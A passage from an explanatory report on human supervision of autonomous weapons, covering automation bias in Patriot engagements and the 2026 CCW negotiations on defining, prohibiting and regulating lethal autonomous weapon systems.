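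*Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI models that audit software, reviews the research on people and finds that explaining a machine's answer can increase over-reliance on it. Explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. If Patriot's software had told the crew that the object was descending towards the battery and had sent no IFF reply, this accurate explanation would probably have made them more confident. A list of friendly aircraft due on that route would have been more useful, because the crew could have checked the track against it.

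Asking people to decide before they see the machine's recommendation also reduces over-reliance, according to the same review. Participants in both aircraft-identification experiments decided first, so the results may underestimate how often people defer when the machine's label appears first, as it did for the Patriot crews. An officer with ten minutes to examine a building could look at the images before seeing the software's classification, but a crew with six seconds would not have time.

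Supervision also depends on how much effort it takes to disagree with the machine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work. The task was data annotation, not targeting, but the lesson is easy to apply to the design of targeting software. If an officer can approve a target with one click but must write a paragraph to reject it, the software encourages approval.

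Ministries rely on training more than on any other safeguard. The French guidelines, for example, cover preparing commanders and operators. The evidence that training works is mixed. The West Point results are encouraging, but the Patriot crews had completed their training, which consisted largely of what the army's board called "rote drills". The Defense Science Board wanted exercises with confusing situations and surprises, and Hawley wants longer training and crews who stay in their jobs. Both proposals are plausible, but the later Patriot tests show that adding new cases to an old course is not enough.

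More reliable software may make supervision harder. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. An operator who rarely sees a wrong classification gets little practice in recognising one.

An emergency stop depends on the same ability. Patriot operators could abort a missile in flight, but the crews that shot down the Tornado and the F/A-18 believed they were firing at enemy missiles, and nobody aborted the shots.

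## The Geneva talks of 2026 and the two-tier approach

Governments can choose their own definition of an autonomous weapon when they write national principles, but in Geneva, where they have discussed these weapons since 2014, they need one that all of them can accept. In September 2026 they agreed on a description that covers many of the weapons France calls partially autonomous. In November they failed to agree to negotiate a treaty.

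### The convention and its guiding principles

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 parties and five protocols. A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably become its sixth.

The parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal that nearly all the others support. The rule also keeps the major military powers in the talks, because the other parties cannot outvote them.

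In 2016 the parties to the CCW set up a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons (GGE on LAWS), according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2019 they endorsed 11 guiding principles. Under these principles, humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons, people remain responsible for decisions to use them, and states must ensure accountability and review the legality of new weapons. States should also reduce risks during design, guard against hacking and theft, and consider how the technology could help forces obey the law. They should not describe the machines as if they were human, or obstruct civilian uses of the technology. The principles also include a statement that the CCW is an appropriate forum for addressing these weapons.

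The last principle the experts added concerns the interaction between people and machines. This interaction may take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life, provided that the weapon's use complies with the law. The principle is compatible with both the Dutch councils' idea of control before launch and a rule that an operator must approve every shot. Governments could agree on it because none had to change its policy.

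In 2023 the parties gave the experts a harder task, to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An instrument can be a treaty or a non-binding text. The group met formally for 30 days over three years to work on a "rolling text", which its chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised after each round.

### Prohibit some weapons, regulate the rest

Under the two-tier approach, states would ban lethal weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulate other weapons with autonomous functions so that people keep enough control over them. France and Germany outlined a version in 2021 and developed it in a July 2022 working paper with Finland, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden. The two tiers correspond closely to France's categories of fully and partially autonomous weapons, and they are open to the same objection,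 that the ban covers only weapons nobody wants.

The 18 December version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) also has two tiers, but draws the line between them differently. Its first tier prohibits the use of autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or otherwise cannot comply with humanitarian law. It also prohibits any use whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. States may keep a minimum number of unlawful weapons for training and developing countermeasures, and must destroy them afterwards. The French ethics committee had left open how far such research could go.

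France's own test, whether a weapon can change its rules, appears only in the second tier. Under that tier, states "should" ensure, among other measures, that the weapon cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention.

The draft's prohibitions therefore do not match the French categories. A drone that can enlarge its own search area over an empty sea is fully autonomous under the French definition, so France rejects it. The draft would advise against the drone but would not clearly prohibit it, as long as its effects stayed predictable. Conversely, a munition that circles over a town for four hours and never changes its rules can be partially autonomous under the French definition. The draft would prohibit that flight if the commander could not foresee what the munition might hit. The draft's test is better for civilians because it depends on the likely effects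 of an attack, although the French test is easier for an engineer to check.

The draft requires "context-appropriate human judgement and control" for the weapons it allows. The British ministry uses "context-appropriate", the United States uses "judgement", and the Dutch councils and the ICRC prefer "control". Each government could find its own policy in the phrase, so the phrase resolves none of their disagreements.

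The accompanying measures are more useful. They include limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks that a weapon may carry out by itself. The French guidelines do not limit the number of attacks. Under the draft, states should also reduce automation bias "as much as possible", but it does not specify how.

### The characterisation of 4 September 2026

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September. In paragraph 25 they "characterise" a lethal autonomous weapon rather than "define" it, which commits governments to less. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari calls the report a diplomatic breakthrough but the characterisation a mixed success, because it leaves key questions open.

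The new definition of an autonomous weapon refers to "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together", where earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated". Sari illustrates the difference with a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the two are not functionally integrated, but they may well operate together. In den Bosch told delegates that the new words meant the same as the old ones. Sari doubts this, and points to networks in which a different sensor or program may contribute to each attack. In a network like Britain's Digital Targeting Web, a frigate's radar might be part of an autonomous weapon one day and not the next, and lawyers might have to review the radar as a weapon.

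The phrase "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" refers to what the system can do, even if its crew never uses the function. A Patriot battery that waits for approval of each launch is still capable of firing automatically.

The phrase "in a way that results in loss of life" was among the most disputed elements in the last week. South Korea and Israel wanted an explicit reference to lethal force. Panama replied that "lethal" has no basis in humanitarian law, which also protects civilians from injury and their property from damage. Belgium feared that the word would exclude cyber weapons, and Switzerland suggested "force" as a compromise. The adopted wording is closer to what South Korea and Israel wanted. Read together with "capable", it probably still covers the Harpy, which aims at radars but can kill their crews. It does not cover a drone that can only jam a radio.

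The December draft's definition of a lethal autonomous weapon includes the words "without intervention by a human being operating the system." Setting the target parameters beforehand does not count as intervention under the draft, so choosing an area and a radar signal for the Harpy does not take it out of the category. A supervisor who watches and does nothing has not intervened either, so the Phalanx in automatic mode is a lethal autonomous weapon under this wording if it can kill the crew of an aircraft.

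### The exception for a specific target

The draft that governments debated in the last week also excluded a system when the people responsible for the attack had determined the specific target or group of targets. Several delegations wanted this so that "fire and forget" missiles would not count as autonomous weapons. Governments disagreed over what makes a group of targets specific.

Norway gave the clearest explanation of the exception on 1 September, recorded in an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). It said this would cover an individual vehicle, such as one with a known licence plate, or a group whose members are together in space and time, such as "that convoy of enemy tanks moving down that road". The exception would not cover three known combatants in different parts of the battlefield, still less everyone who has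 the characteristic of being an enemy combatant.

Ireland considered the exception a loophole. According to the United Nations transcript of the previous day's session, it had argued that an operator's assessment of a target gets worse the longer and farther a weapon travels. Suppose an officer picks out a tank convoy at 14:00 and a munition reaches it at 14:20, when the tanks have stopped among refugees. The weapon is exempt from the rules because the officer determined the target, even though the officer's information is out of date. Brazil proposed that the exception apply only if people had also determined the moment and circumstances of the attack.

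The objections to Brazil's proposal were practical. China pointed out that weapons set off by the target itself have existed since the First World War, and nobody can fix in advance the moment they will go off. Requiring that moment to be fixed would bring many non-autonomous weapons into the category. Singapore observed that a commander can anticipate circumstances but cannot determine them, and suggested wording that reflected this. Its version would make the commander consider how the situation might change, which is roughly what the duty of precaution already requires.

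### Whether a French partially autonomous weapon is covered

The four French drones that search an area for one model of rocket launcher fit the expert group's earlier wording, which the National Assembly borrowed. They also fit the 2026 characterisation, because their warheads can kill a launcher's crew. The exception for a specific target would not cover them, at least on Norway's reading, because a model and an area describe a category of targets.

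The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* gives a legal reason for treating categories differently. The duty to verify a target applies to the particular object under attack. Knowing that rocket launchers are military objectives does not show that a sensor has detected a launcher rather than a civilian vehicle, such as an ice-cream van. If nobody looks at the object before the attack, either the machine must check it or the commander must have made sure that nothing similar could be there.

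Other weapons in the French category fall outside the characterisation. If a drone identifies and classifies vehicles but cannot fire until an officer approves, it cannot engage without intervention. If an officer marks one tank and the drone only works out how to reach it, the exception for a specific target would apply. The French ethics committee would call both drones partially autonomous if they had the required safeguards and limits. Whether a weapon in this category meets the characterisation therefore depends on which critical functions command has assigned to it and how narrowly command has described the target.

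France would not necessarily have to give up the four drones. In a two-tier instrument, a weapon that meets the characterisation is subject to the rules but not automatically banned, and the drones could comply with them. But France would have to call them "lethal autonomous weapon systems", the name its ethics committee reserves for weapons that France refuses. It would also be harder to defend the committee's request that any international ban exclude partially autonomous weapons, since a ban on particular uses could affect them.

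The rules do not cover software that only proposes targets, and SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, reached the same conclusion about the rolling text. The words "operating together" may bring such software under the rules if it feeds a weapon directly. A program like Lavender could become a component of an autonomous weapon if officers no longer had to approve each name, but even a hurried approval keeps the whole system outside the rules.

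### The Red Cross and weapons that target people

The ICRC wants binding rules that go beyond existing law. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) called the draft report a strong and sufficient basis for negotiations but said it lacked two essential limits.

One proposed rule would ban developing or using autonomous weapons that are triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile represents a person in some other way. The quoted phrase closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty that bans them. The rule depends on what the weapon is meant to find, so a drone that searches for tanks would remain lawful under it even though a tank has a crew, while a drone that searches for soldiers would not. The rule would also prohibit drones programmed to eliminate any presence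 in a zone, like those that reportedly killed soldiers in Ukraine.

The ICRC argues that it is difficult to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not create a significant risk of breaking the law. It may attack civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers. The ICRC adds that police forces might start to use these weapons, although human rights law allows police to use force only as a last resort. Armed groups and criminals might also acquire the weapons.

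The other missing limit would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, which would exclude vehicles that are targets only while they carry troops. The December draft included a restriction to "military objects", but it was later removed.

Russia rejects all new prohibitions, including this one. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, it told a preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing arguments for them and that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce the harm of war. In 2023, the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, Poland and South Korea proposed draft articles that would prohibit autonomous weapons designed to attack civilians. But the articles contain no general ban on letting a machine select enemy soldiers, who are lawful targets.

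The Dutch councils replied to the ICRC that the risk to civilians is sometimes minimal. That is true of a trench line from which all civilians have fled, but it does not answer the point about surrender. Until somebody demonstrates a sensor that reliably recognises a surrendering soldier in battle, the ICRC has the stronger argument on weapons that search for people. That argument is less conclusive about a general ban on developing such weapons, because development might improve recognition.

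### The United States, Russia and China

The United States bases its policy in Geneva on existing law. The 2023 draft articles contain both prohibitions and regulations, so the United States does not object to two tiers as such. The articles would also rule out weapons designed to conduct attacks for which no commander or operator would be responsible. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the American delegation preferred voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions during the review conference. Voluntary norms are quicker to revise, and a government that believes autonomy can make attacks more precise has a reason to avoid rules that may soon be out of date.

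Russia holds that humanitarian law already applies fully to these weapons. It accepts that human control is important for compliance but wants each state to decide what form that control takes. It also insists that the CCW is the best forum and that moving the subject elsewhere would be counterproductive. In September, Russia welcomed the experts' report and asked that the group remain "a forum for discussions".

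At the same meeting, Austria responded to the Russian and American reliance on existing law by warning that many different national interpretations could undermine that law. The national principles support this warning. French, American, British and Dutch officials all accept the rules on distinction and precaution, but they disagree about whether a commander may leave a weapon unsupervised, and for how long.

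China has proposed its own two-tier approach. In 2018 it listed five features of a lethal autonomous weapon: a lethal payload, no human intervention or control at any stage, no means of ending the attack, indiscriminate effects, and an ability to learn and expand its functions beyond human expectations. A 2022 Chinese working paper called weapons with these features unacceptable and proposed prohibiting them. Other autonomous weapons could be acceptable if they stayed under human control. The proposed ban would cover almost nothing an armed force might want. It would add little protection, because weapons that kill regardless of circumstances are already unlawful, and it would not cover a drone with an abort button.

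China nevertheless joined the consensus on the much broader characterisation of September 2026. This may be a smaller concession than it seems, because the experts recommended that governments endorse the elements without prejudice to later discussions. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed in November 2026 that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements after their talks.

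### The campaign for a treaty

Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international coalition campaigning for a treaty, told governments in August that they should start negotiations at the November conference. By its count, more than 70 states, 66 of them parties to the CCW, were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. A year earlier, Brazil had spoken for 42 such states, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

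The September report disappointed many of these states. Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been cut. It still wanted to use the remaining text as the basis for a treaty. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reached much the same conclusion. The campaigners' choice was tactical, since they could try to restore lost provisions during negotiations but needed a mandate to negotiate first.

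### The review conference of November 2026

The conference began on Monday 16 November with a dispute over observers' rights, which *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (Arete News, 2026) blamed on Russia. France's human rights commission had called for a binding protocol six days earlier. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted one.

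*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a clear majority early in the week supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. About a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. By Thursday evening, all the operative parts were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. On Friday the "protocol" became a "framework protocol", then a protocol again, and later an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements.

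At about two on Saturday morning, the draft text still proposed to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the phrase was gone, although the convention's full title contains both "prohibitions" and "restrictions". The parties accepted that version.

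Løvold, who wants states to pursue a treaty elsewhere, blames both Russia and the United States for weakening the text during the week, but the account of the last night points mainly to Russia. JURIST's report also shows that the United States opposed an immediate treaty, but neither source shows that it would have blocked the final compromise alone.

Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate for a treaty. Stop Killer Robots had by then counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. That figure cannot be compared directly with the earlier 70, because being open to a treaty is a weaker commitment than being ready to negotiate on a particular text. On 3 December, *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a post on the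 ICRC's Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, renewed the call for a ban on weapons that target people.

The experts will meet in 2027 and 2028 to write the instrument by consensus. They can still propose prohibitions and restrictions, but the mandate does not require them to. Once the text is ready, the parties will decide whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. A government that dislikes a rule can therefore block it during drafting, or accept it and later prevent it from becoming binding.

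States that want a treaty could instead negotiate one outside the CCW, where they could adopt it by a vote. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines did this in the 1990s, after the CCW produced only weaker rules. The United States, Russia and China never joined the resulting treaty. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could contain the ICRC's ban in full, but at first it would probably bind mostly states already willing to accept limits.
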